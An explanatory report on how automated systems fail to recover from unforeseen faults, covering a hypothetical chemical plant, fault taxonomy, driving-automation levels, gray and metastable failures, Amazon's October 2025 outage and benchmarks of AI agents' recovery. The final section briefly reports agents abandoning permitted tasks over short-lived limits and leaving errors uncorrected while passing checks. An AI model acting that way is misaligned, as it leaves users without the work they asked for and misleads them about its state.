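# When automated systems fail: the limits of machine recovery, human oversight and responsibility

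## What do automation, failure and responsibility mean here?

Automation is the use of machines, without step-by-step human direction, to do tasks that people did or could do. Examples range from simple thermostats to more complex systems such as autopilots, driverless taxis and AI programs that book customers' travel. These systems generally cope with the breakdowns their designers foresaw, but mostly depend on people to deal with the rest. Those people have to notice that something is wrong, take control or call for help, and perhaps answer for the harm afterwards. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have all studied this arrangement, but they do not always mean the same thing by "automation", "failure" and "responsibility".

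"Automation" has a narrow and a wide definition. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, limits the word to functions that a human formerly carried out. A textbook chapter, also titled *Automation*, quotes a definition that adds functions a person "conceivably could" carry out. The wide definition is more useful today because much software does work that was never a person's job.

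### A cooling controller with a drifting sensor

In a reactor at a hypothetical chemical plant, two liquids combine and give off heat. An automatic controller keeps the mixture at 80°C. Once a second, the controller reads a temperature sensor. If the reading is above 80°C, it opens a cooling-water valve a little further; if below, it closes the valve a little.

The designers planned for several breakdowns, writing a rule to detect each one and a response to it. If the sensor's wire snaps and the reading vanishes, the controller opens the valve fully and sounds an alarm. If the valve jams, a flow meter registers too little water and a second valve opens. A standby pump starts when the main pump loses power, and a reading above 90°C shuts off the supply of ingredients.

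No one wrote a rule for slow sensor drift. The sensor's probe starts to corrode, and its reading falls about one degree further below the true temperature each month. The controller keeps the reading at 80°C, so after six months the mixture is at 86°C, and the control-room screen has shown a level line the whole time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) observed that automatic control can camouflage a developing failure in this way. The 90°C cut-off gives no protection because it relies on the same sensor. After a year the mixture reaches 92°C, and a second reaction starts that produces heat faster than the cooling water can remove it. Pressure builds, a relief valve opens, and the fumes injure a neighbour.

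### Fault, error and failure

Computer scientists distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though in everyday speech the corrosion, the false reading and the release of fumes might all be called "the fault". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the plant, the fault is the corroded probe, the error is the number 80 in the controller's memory when the true value is 86, and the failure is the shortage of cooling water.

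Months can pass between a fault and the error it causes, or between that error and a failure. If the product tolerates three degrees either way, the plant can run harmlessly for a whole season with a false number in memory. Many errors never cause a failure, because a later value overwrites them or no calculation uses them. The chain also repeats at every scale, because the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it. For example, an engineer at the sensor factory would call the false reading a failure, while the programmer of the controller would call it an external fault.

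Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by a system's function, not by the written description of that function. The controller met its specification by holding the reading at 80, but the plant still failed by this standard, and the specification was itself faulty. They accept that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was one.

An error that sets off no alarm or message when it occurs is a silent error. Avižienis and colleagues use "latent" for errors that are present but undetected, and the drifting reading is both. (They give "silent failure" a different meaning: output that stops altogether, which is usually much easier to notice.)

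### Recovery, fallback and safe state

Recovery means noticing an error, repairing its effects and returning to correct operation. Engineers have three basic ways to repair the error. Rollback returns the system to an earlier saved state, such as last night's copy of a database. It is of limited use in a chemical plant, because restoring a saved state doesn't undo reactions that have already happened. Rollforward takes the system to a new state that is free of the detected error. Compensation uses spare information to mask the error. With three sensors, for example, a controller can act on the middle reading, so one drifting sensor does little damage. None of these methods removes the fault itself, so a corroded sensor will keep producing false readings until someone disconnects or replaces it.

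How much any of this helps depends on which faults the designers anticipated. The usual measure is coverage, the probability that a technique works given that a fault of the assumed class has occurred. If the plant's responses succeed in 99 of every 100 cases of snapped wires, jammed valves and dead pumps, coverage is 0.99. But suppose one in five real faults belongs to none of those classes, and the plant has no response to it. The plant then handles 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%, of all faults. Perfecting its responses to the three assumed classes would raise that only to 80%.

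Avižienis and colleagues call this second shortfall a lack of fault assumption coverage, meaning that the faults that occur are not the ones the designers assumed. The three-sensor plant can fail this way too. Taking the middle reading works if the sensors fail independently, but one corrosive liquid can damage all three. An unanticipated failure, such as the drift, is one for which the designers wrote no detection rule or response.

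When the automation cannot recover, a person or another system must act as the fallback. Vehicle standards tend to use the word for the response rather than for the person or system that makes it. Standardland's glossary entry *fallback* covers both a person taking over the driving and an automated system reaching a safe condition by itself.

The fallback's job is much easier when there is a safe state, a condition in which the system can wait without causing harm. In driving, this is called a "minimal risk condition". The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) defines it as a condition to which a user or an automated system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. Parking the car off the road is usually enough. The plant also has a safe state, with the ingredients shut off and the cooling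 water at full flow, but an aircraft has none until it lands. Even a good safe state helps little unless a person or a machine notices that it is needed, and in the plant neither does.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council compared what people and machines each do better, as groundwork for a national air traffic control system. Engineers call the result the Fitts list, after the psychologist Paul Fitts. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) gives a version in which machines are better at speed, power, consistency and literal memory, while people are better at handling variation and correcting errors. Dividing work according to such a list therefore leaves people to handle recovery from surprises.

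Critics of the list object that it treats people and machines as interchangeable parts, as if the only question were where to substitute one for the other. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) make the underlying point in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*: automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A plant operator who no longer turns the valve by hand has a different job, and probably a weaker feel for how the reactor behaves.

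Cummings prefers to sort tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Holding a temperature steady is a skill-based task with constant feedback, which suits a machine. Following the procedure for a jammed valve is rule-based, and a machine can do it reliably if it picks the right procedure. Diagnosing a bad sensor from a perfectly steady reading and a spoiled product takes knowledge of the whole plant. In 2014 she left that kind of reasoning mainly to people. The boundary between human and machine tasks has moved since, but her reason for caution still applies to conventional controllers, which can account only for variables identified at the design stage.

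A second tradition classifies automation by how much authority the machine has. A widely used ten-level scale grew out of *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before it acts. From level 7 upward it acts on its own, and the levels differ in what the person is told: at 7 the computer always reports what it did, at 8 only if asked, at 9 only if its program selects the event for reporting, and at 10 it ignores the person entirely.

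A single number can hide differences between the parts of a task, and Parasuraman and colleagues applied the scale separately to four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The plant's owners might try to make it safer by moving the choice of action down to level 5, so that an operator had to approve every change to the valve. The operator would see a reading of 80 and approve the change. The error enters while the machine is gathering information on its own, so a human check on the choice of action cannot catch it without an independent source of information, such as a second thermometer.

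People often summarise these scales by describing where a person stands in relation to a "loop". A person is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act without a human decision, as at level 5. A person is "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while someone watches and can step in, roughly levels 6 and 7. A person is "out of the loop" if the machine decides and acts without human involvement. Psychologists also use "out of the loop" for a supervisor who has lost track of events, so someone assigned to be on the loop can still be out of it in this second sense.

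Being on the loop is a form of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. It adds that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is necessary and have enough control to take it.

The standard scale for driving automation in road vehicles is J3016, from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The September 2026 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, rewords the short descriptions of the six levels to make it clearer when a human has to drive.

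| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives | The driver |
| 1 | Supports steering or speed | Supervises continually | The driver |
| 2 | Supports steering and speed | Supervises continually | The driver |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | Stays ready to drive | The person, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
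| 4 | Drives under defined conditions | Need not drive to reduce risk | The system |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Need not drive | The system |

A level describes the feature in use, not the car, so the same car can be at Level 2 in town and Level 3 on a motorway.

A Level 3 system relies on a person who, according to FAME's European glossary entry *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), is qualified to drive and receptive both to requests to intervene and to obvious failures. The car may be able to stop itself on a clear hard shoulder, but as Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* explains, it cannot guarantee a safe stop in every case. This makes Level 3 awkward, because the person may be uninvolved in the driving for an hour and then suddenly be the only fallback. A fault like the plant's drifting sensor would be worse still, since it might produce neither an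 alert nor an obvious failure.

Level 4 removes the driver from this chain, but companies still employ remote assistants to support driverless vehicles. In August, the industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026) published guidance on training and assessing these assistants.

### Four senses of responsibility

"She was responsible for the accident" can mean that she caused it, that she had a duty to prevent it, that she deserves blame for it, or that she is liable, meaning the law requires her to pay compensation or bear a penalty. One person may be responsible in all four senses, but in the plant each sense applies to a different party.

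Suppose investigators trace the corrosion to a cleaning contractor, who washed the reactor with a solvent that attacked the probe. The solvent's label carried no warning and the contractor had no reason to expect damage, so the contractor is only a cause of the accident. An instrument technician had the duty to check the sensor every three months and was ready to do it. The plant manager deserves the blame for cancelling the checks to avoid stopping production, knowing what they were for. The injured neighbour sues the company that owns the plant, and the company has to pay because, in this example, local law makes owners of hazardous plants liable for escaping fumes whether or not they were careless.

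The manager's decision and the designers' choice to run the cut-off from the same sensor were also causes, along with the contractor. Avižienis and colleagues count decisions like the manager's among a system's faults. Such decisions are deliberate but not malicious, often result from an economic trade-off, and are often recognised as faults only after something has failed. Their phrase "adjudged or hypothesized cause" fits because investigators have to decide how far back to trace the chain, and that decision affects whose conduct comes under scrutiny.

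The levels of driving automation mainly define the driver's and the system's duties. According to SAE International, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. Liability is a separate matter and can depend on which system is in use. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that the manufacturer bears liability while a Level 3 system is active, whereas the driver remains responsible with an advanced Level 2 system. The manufacturer's liability is one reason, along with high cost and weak demand, that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's revised 7 Series.

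A duty can also fall on someone who has no means of fulfilling it. The plant's night operator watches the reactor temperature as instructed, but the screen shows 80. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight arrangements like this, which give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. Blaming the operator would be unfair. If the manager had acted reasonably too, blaming anyone might be unfair. Philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap.

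## Why do automated systems fail to repair failures nobody planned for?

The chemical plant failed because no recovery rule covered a drifting sensor and the controller had no second thermometer to reveal the drift. Its existing rules did not malfunction. Most evidence about how common such problems are comes from large computing services. These run on so many machines that some are always broken, so engineers automate recovery wherever they can, and the operators often publish accounts of when it fails. The accounts also describe problems that the plant did not have: recovery code that hardly anyone has tested, and recovery actions that prolong the failure they are supposed to end.

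### Rules for listed failures

A conventional recovery rule pairs a condition with a response. If the condition never occurs, the response never runs, even in a situation the rule's author would obviously have wanted it to cover.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has a Support Center where customers report problems. The Support Center looks up account details in another system, and its designers built in a bypass so that it could carry on if a lookup failed. During a major outage in October 2025, the lookups succeeded but returned invalid answers, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). The bypass was designed only for failed lookups, so it did not operate, and the Support Center shut out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

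*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) describes a worse case in a file system that keeps several copies of every block of data. When a computer reads a copy and finds it garbled, it reports the copy to a central server, which stops using it. This is sensible unless the computer's own memory garbled the data. One computer with faulty memory reported corruption in almost everything it read. The central server accepted the reports without checking them and stopped using every copy, so all users lost the data.

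Designers can add a rule after each such incident, but they are unlikely to cover every failure, because many failures depend on combinations of events. Of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, 77% required more than one event, and the order of events mattered in 88% of those. Ten kinds of event can form 720 sequences of three, even if none repeats.

### Gray failure

Automatic recovery needs something to judge whether a system is healthy and something to act on that judgement. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) call these the observer and the reactor in *Gray Failure*. Drawing on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, they define a gray failure as one in which at least one application using the system finds it unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. The reactor then does not act. The drifting sensor fits this definition well, because anyone who tested the plant's product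 could have found a problem that the controller did not detect.

Many monitoring systems rely on heartbeats, regular signals that a component sends to show it is running. If the part of a program that answers requests hangs while the part that sends heartbeats keeps working, users get no response but the monitor records the program as healthy. In one Azure case, a software bug cut off customers' virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one) from the network. Their heartbeats still reached the monitor through a program on the same physical machine, which didn't use the broken connection, so nothing restarted the virtual machines until customers complained.

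Spare equipment can make gray failure more damaging. Suppose a request to a website fans out to 100 servers, and the message to each server goes through one of *n* core switches, chosen at random. The chance that the request uses a particular switch at least once is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^100. With 16 switches this is 99.8%, so one switch that silently drops some of its traffic can delay almost every request. If each switch has a 1% chance of dropping traffic this way, the chance that at least one does rises from 3.9% with four switches to 14.9% with 16. Extra switches still protect against a switch that stops completely, because the network routes traffic around it.

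Automatic repairs can also spread a failure when monitoring misjudges the problem. One Azure storage server was running out of room, but a reporting bug hid the shortage from the program that decided where to store data. That program kept sending data until the server crashed, and an automatic reboot brought it back with the same shortage. After several crashes, a failure detector took the server out of service. Its work moved to other servers, which then ran short of room too, and the failure spread.

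Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring several indicators of a system's health instead of a heartbeat alone, sending test traffic that imitates customers' use, and pooling observations from many machines. These measures are only a partial solution, because a cloud provider cannot track what every customer's application experiences, and heavy test traffic burdens a system that is already performing poorly. Huang and colleagues also attribute most cloud incidents to gray failure, based on the judgement of experienced engineers rather than a count. They add that when a failure detector identifies the wrong component, teams sometimes blame one another because nobody has clear evidence of the true cause.

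### Untested recovery code

Error-handling code runs only when something goes wrong, so it gets much less use than the code around it. Yuan and colleagues examined 198 randomly selected failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many computers. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or data. In 44 of those 48 (92%), the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal and then mishandled it.

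The developers had rarely forgotten to check for errors. Their responses were the problem:

| What the error-handling code did | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored the error, or only recorded it in a log | 25% |
| Shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
| Contained a note such as "TODO" in place of a full response | 2% |
| Responded so badly that any test running the code would have exposed the mistake | 23% |
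| Failed in a complex way that developers had not anticipated | 34% |

Only about a third of these catastrophes came from situations nobody had foreseen. In most of the others, a programmer had written code to catch the error but had given little thought to what should happen next. In one case, error-handling code marked "TODO" brought down a production cluster of 4,000 machines.

Programmers' comments help to explain why error handling is neglected. Several said that an error would never happen, but one was wrong because a number could grow too large for the space allotted to it. Another programmer wrote, "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." Programmers facing deadlines also favour new features over error handling, and other suppliers often document poorly the errors their software can produce. Yuan and colleagues built a tool, Aspirator, to find the simplest mistakes. It found five empty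 error handlers in its own code, and 121 bugs and 379 doubtful practices in nine other systems. One developer objected, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception", but developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 cases that the team reported to them.

Many of the 198 failures were preventable, since a unit test, a small automatic check on one piece of code, could reproduce 77% of them. But these systems had already been tested extensively, in some cases with deliberately injected errors, and 38% of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. The sample covers only one family of software, so the 92% figure may not carry over to aircraft or chemical plants. It still shows that the existence of a rule is weak evidence that the rule works.

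### Metastable failure

Some recovery actions create conditions that trigger the same actions again. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) coined the term "metastable failure" for a breakdown that outlasts its original cause, and observed that such failures are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) describe how a trigger, such as a surge in traffic or a loss of capacity, overloads the system. A feedback loop, which they call the sustaining effect, then keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone.

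The most familiar example is the retry storm. If a program gets no answer to a request within a set time, it usually sends the request again. This works well when the first request got lost, but when the server is slow because it is overloaded, repeated requests add to its load. In an example from a presentation by Huang and colleagues, a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background task then cuts its capacity to 600, and each client repeats its request once.

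| Stage | Capacity per second | New requests | Repeats | Total load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Background task starts | 600 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Clients run out of patience | 600 | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Background task ends | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |

In the last row, the service is back at full capacity but still overloaded. Its queue keeps growing, so every request waits past the time limit and every client sends a second one. It spends much of its time on requests that clients have abandoned or that it has already answered. An engineer who finds and stops the background task will see no improvement.

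Someone has to break the loop to end the storm. If each request can turn into at most two, the service will recover once new requests fall below 500 a second (its capacity of 1,000 divided by 2), because it can then handle even the doubled load. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that a system cannot suffer a metastable failure if its normal load is below its normal capacity divided by the greatest possible amplification. Above that threshold, the system is in what they call a vulnerable state. With two repeats allowed per request, the threshold for this service falls to 333 requests a second, and with unlimited repeats no load is safe.

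The service was therefore vulnerable at 700 requests a second, before anything went wrong. Operators accept this risk because spare capacity is expensive. For instance, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support a service receiving 3,000 if a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives all 3,000, ten times what it can handle.

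Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and added one case from inside Twitter. They identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade were metastable. The reports often lacked detail, and the researchers marked several cases as only plausible, so the counts are rough. One case supports their threshold, because a cluster running at 10% to 30% of its capacity recovered by itself once the trigger ended.

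As queues grew in the Twitter failure, programs used more memory and had to spend longer clearing out data they no longer needed. This slowed them down, which made the queues longer even without retries.

Later work has made the theory more exact. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle an average of 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for a response before retrying, up to three times. In the simulation, the arrival rate rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returned to normal. Ten minutes later the queue was still full because of retries. By a rough calculation, a request with 90 others ahead of it waits about nine seconds, so clients begin to retry in large numbers once the queue is around that long.

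Their mathematical model tracks the length of the queue and the number of requests waiting to be retried. Short queues tend to shrink, but a queue beyond a critical length tends to grow if enough retries are waiting. Without retries, there is no such critical length. They also proved that a full queue in the model will eventually empty by chance, though the wait can be far too long to be useful. In the simulation, limiting arrivals to eight a second brought quick recovery. The 2022 threshold would guarantee safety only below 2.5 a second (10 divided by four attempts), so it can greatly overstate how much traffic engineers need to turn away.

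*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to combinations of components that would each settle down if left alone. It proves that, within its model, a metastable failure requires a cycle in which one component's attempt to recover can disturb the next. The cycle does not always cause a failure, because the outcome depends heavily on the order in which the components do their work. In a retry storm, for example, a server that prioritizes new requests over repeats can escape the overload without turning customers away.

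The paper's main case comes from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where a program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. When a server missed its heartbeats, the manager put it to sleep and woke a replacement. After several servers crashed, the remaining ones became overloaded and missed heartbeats too. The manager put them to sleep at once, but replacements took longer to wake, so the load on the servers still active rose again. When the replacements woke, they were overloaded too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

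Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command until the replacements have had time to start. They proved that it recovers, assuming for simplicity that overload vanishes as soon as enough servers are active. They look for such loops by analysing designs in advance, which matters because ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding them. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues point out in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that there are too many possible combinations of settings to test without first narrowing them down.

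### Amazon's outage of October 2025

The outage that disabled the Support Center began in Northern Virginia late on 19 October 2025 and lasted more than 14 hours. It started with DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses. Two pieces of software keep its directory entries up to date. A Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the addresses to use, and three independent copies of an Enactor install the plans. AWS gave the Enactor few dependencies so that it could help with recovery "in any scenario". In the company's own account, the failure unfolded as follows:

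1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, which it was. It then met unusually long delays, for which AWS gives no cause.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly installed one of them and began to delete old plans.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its own old one. Its earlier check was now out of date, and it did not check again.
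4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, although that plan was now in use. This removed every address from the entry.
5. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could install another plan.

Having three Enactors did not prevent the failure, because it arose from two of them working at very different speeds. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB in the region. Engineers traced the problem to the directory by 12:38 a.m. and restored the entries by 2:25 a.m.

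The original fault had been resolved, but the outage continued for almost 12 hours. AWS rents out virtual machines through a service called EC2. Its server manager holds a lease, or temporary claim, on each physical server and must renew contact every few minutes through a process that relies on DynamoDB. Many leases had expired during the night. When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to re-establish them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it meets the definition of a metastable failure. Engineers had no established recovery procedure. After trying several remedies, they restricted incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected machines to clear the queues. The manager had all its leases back by 5:28 a.m.

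New virtual machines could then start, but a backlog in another system left many without a working network connection at first. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, run health checks and remove whatever fails. These checks began to alternate between failing and passing even where the underlying equipment was healthy, roughly the opposite of a gray failure. The extra work slowed the checking system, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took usable capacity out of service. Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 a.m., which ended the connection errors, and switched it back on at 2:09 p.m.

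Automatic repair also caused trouble in Redshift, a data-analysis service, when it tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. No replacements could start, so some customers' systems were stuck halfway through the change, and staff did not finish restoring them until the next morning.

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the timing fault and add safeguards. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once and to add new tests of the server manager's recovery process. These changes are sensible, but most of them address sequences of events that AWS has already seen.

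### Woods on brittleness

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, gives a more general explanation for such collapses in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016). Every system has finite resources and a changing environment, so events will sometimes push it beyond the range it can handle. A brittle system's performance drops suddenly at the edge of that range. Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, the ability to keep working beyond that range by finding new resources, responses and priorities. A hospital emergency department does this when it reorganises its work after a mass-casualty accident.

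In this account, a surprise shows that the designers' model of the world was wrong, not just that something improbable happened. Better estimates of how often sensor wires snap would therefore not have saved the chemical plant. Woods also proposes measuring how close a system is to collapse by comparing its remaining capacity with what current and coming events will require. A system is saturated when that capacity runs out. The service in the retry example seemed to have 30% of its capacity to spare, but retries could demand far more.

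Woods describes three patterns of breakdown. In "decompensation", problems pile up faster than the system can respond, as they did for Amazon's server manager. Groups "working at cross-purposes" each pursue a reasonable local goal but undermine one another, much like the gaming platform's servers and cluster manager. Organisations can also get "stuck in outdated approaches" by explaining away signs that their methods have stopped working. His example is NASA, which was under pressure to keep to its plans and discounted evidence of danger before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

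People often supply the flexibility that the technology lacks. In his lecture *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods argues that systems as designed are more brittle than their owners realise, but fail less often than their brittleness would suggest because people adapt to fill the gaps. He has warned about brittle automation since 1987, and complains that developers keep expecting the next technical advance to remove the problem.

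He is right that no advance can remove every limit, but AI agents able to devise new responses on the spot could greatly extend what automated systems can handle. People may not always be able to handle more than machines can. The theory also rests largely on case studies of systems that adapted well or collapsed, and brittleness is easier to recognise in a past failure than to measure in a system that is still working.

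### Are outages a biased sample?

A defender of automation could fairly object that nearly all the evidence so far concerns recoveries that went wrong. When a switch stops and the network sends traffic another way, users usually notice nothing and nobody writes a report. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their study missed the many errors that software caught and handled correctly. AWS promises public summaries only for failures with broad and significant effects on customers, and the survey of metastable failures relied on published reports of this kind.

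The 92% figure is the share of catastrophes that involved a mishandled error. It doesn't measure how often software mishandles errors. Suppose a service meets a million errors a year and handles 999,990 of them properly. If the other ten cause outages, a study of those outages will find bad error handling in every one. That finding would not justify having people handle the million errors instead.

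But a high overall success rate does not show that automation can handle surprises. The chemical plant handled about 79% of all faults but none of the unlisted ones. Counting repairs also gives a crashed server the same weight as an outage that disrupts airlines and payment systems for hours. Overloads and cascading failures can spread from one component to a whole service, so a tiny share of faults may cause most of the harm.

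The records also have gaps that make automation look better than it is. A gray failure that no customer reports looks like normal operation. If Woods is right, some of automation's apparent successes were due to employees who noticed a problem early and worked around it.

The objection applies less to one of Yuan and colleagues' findings, that mishandled errors played a part in 92% of the catastrophic failures but only 25% of the milder ones. Both groups consist of failures, so the lack of data on successful recoveries cannot explain the difference. To find out how often automation repairs failures nobody planned for, researchers would need records of every fault, including those no user noticed, and would have to know which ones the designers had foreseen.

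## Can AI agents recover from their own mistakes?

An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps, using tools that change things in the world, and does not depend on recovery rules written in advance. Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. They can read an unfamiliar error message, search records and try a repair that no designer specified. In the chemical plant, an agent with access to laboratory reports might connect a spoiled batch with a suspiciously steady temperature reading and ask for a second thermometer.

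But an agent can also make far more kinds of mistakes than a valve controller. In late 2026, several research teams tested how well agents recover, and found that it depended heavily on whether anything alerted the agent to the problem.

### Repairing cloud outages

Cloud outages are an obvious place to try agents because fixed rules work unevenly on them. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into a live cloud system to create 90 problems. Leading agents handled some kinds of failure much better than others, and their end-to-end results differed by up to 40%.

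Agents seem to be better at finding faults than at fixing them. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), they often located the fault but rarely turned the diagnosis into a timely repair as the load on the system rose. That would be a serious weakness in a retry storm, where repeated requests add to the load. Even a correct diagnosis may be poorly supported. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested 11 language models on 754 fault cases and found that agents could name the faulty component and the type of fault without completing the chain of evidence. An engineer given such a diagnosis has to trust it or repeat the investigation.

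Repairs can also do harm, as several did during Amazon's outage. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether an agent's repair is safe as well as whether it works, using 20 incidents in real open-source software.

Researchers chose and injected the faults behind most of these problems, so they had anticipated the problems, and the agents had not caused them. Recovering from its own mistake is a different task for an agent, because it first has to treat its earlier actions as possibly wrong.

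### Failures with an error message

Agents do best when a tool reports that it has failed. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on a private copy of GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track tasks. Each agent had to read some files, open one new task, write a report and check the result. The test interrupted it with errors, such as a refusal with an instruction to wait five seconds. In one set of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 84 of 96, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 of the 95 with a known outcome. Both models completed every case where recovery was possible. GPT-4o mini, a much older model, succeeded in 67 of 96.

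However, the agents' instructions supplied the exact wording of the task and the report, and a conventional program around the model handled some of the recovery. Gupta did not repeat these runs without that program, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to the models.

Advice could also make recovery worse. In an earlier comparison, some agents received advice that listed the unfinished steps and ended by telling them to report the work as incomplete if any step remained blocked. Others were only told to take another turn. GPT-4o mini failed with the advice but succeeded without it in 20 matched pairs, and did the reverse in two. In each of the 20, the agent with the advice gave up because of a limit that would have lifted within one to five seconds. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol did worse with the advice in 17 of 215 pairs and better in none.

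An error message can leave out whether the action succeeded. Suppose an agent renews a subscription for $1,200, the payment goes through, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent learns only that the request timed out, and if it tries again, the customer pays twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery by running each task with and without a fault, and scored recovery only on tasks that the agent could complete without one. Using simple retries, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 together recovered in 78% of cases when the connection failed before the request took effect. When it failed after the request took effect but before the confirmation arrived, they recovered in 21% of cases, and 58% of all runs produced a duplicate action. On four tasks where a fault could interrupt a change halfway, retrying alone never worked, but checking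 the system's state first led to recovery in 26% of cases.

The low figures reflect the test's retry method as well as the models, because it resent failed requests up to three times after any error. The most effective remedy, also conventional, was to give every server a way to recognise and ignore repeated requests. This raised recovery from lost confirmations to 97%, with no duplicates. The main study used two small Llama models, which completed 84% of tasks without a fault and recovered in 47% of the cases they were capable of completing.

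### Silent errors

When an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the tool still returns a success message. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected errors like this from agents' own work. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, made 4,568 attempts at simulated tasks such as customer service for a phone company, share trading and managing personal apps. The researchers selected 129 errors and saved the state of the system immediately after each. Twelve models then continued from these saved states, so they could be compared on identical errors.

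Each model faced each error under four levels of help. At the first level, it received no help. At the second, it received a notice that an earlier action was a mistake, and at the third, the notice also identified the action. At the fourth, the model also received repair guidance, which included a description of the damage, a tested way to undo it where one existed, and an explanation of when to involve the user.

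| Help given | GPT-6.1 Sol: corrected the error | GPT-6.1 Sol: fully recovered | All 12 models: corrected the error | All 12 models: fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice of a mistake | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location of the mistake | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair guidance | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1 Sol performed best of the 12 models, though it and one other model did not do the personal-app tasks. Surprisingly, in the customer-service tests, 11 of the 12 models corrected nothing until they received repair guidance, even when a notice named the exact action that was wrong. This suggests that detecting errors was not the main obstacle in these tests.

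Dokme and colleagues separately score whether an agent corrects the error, finishes the task and tells the user, because it can do any one of these without the others. In the personal-app tests, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own check left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. With repair guidance, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten customer-service errors but never finished what the customer had asked for. gpt-oss-20b told the customer about the error in 61% of its guided runs on fixable customer-service errors but corrected none of them. Models told the customer less often when they had no guidance. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 74% of these unguided runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%.

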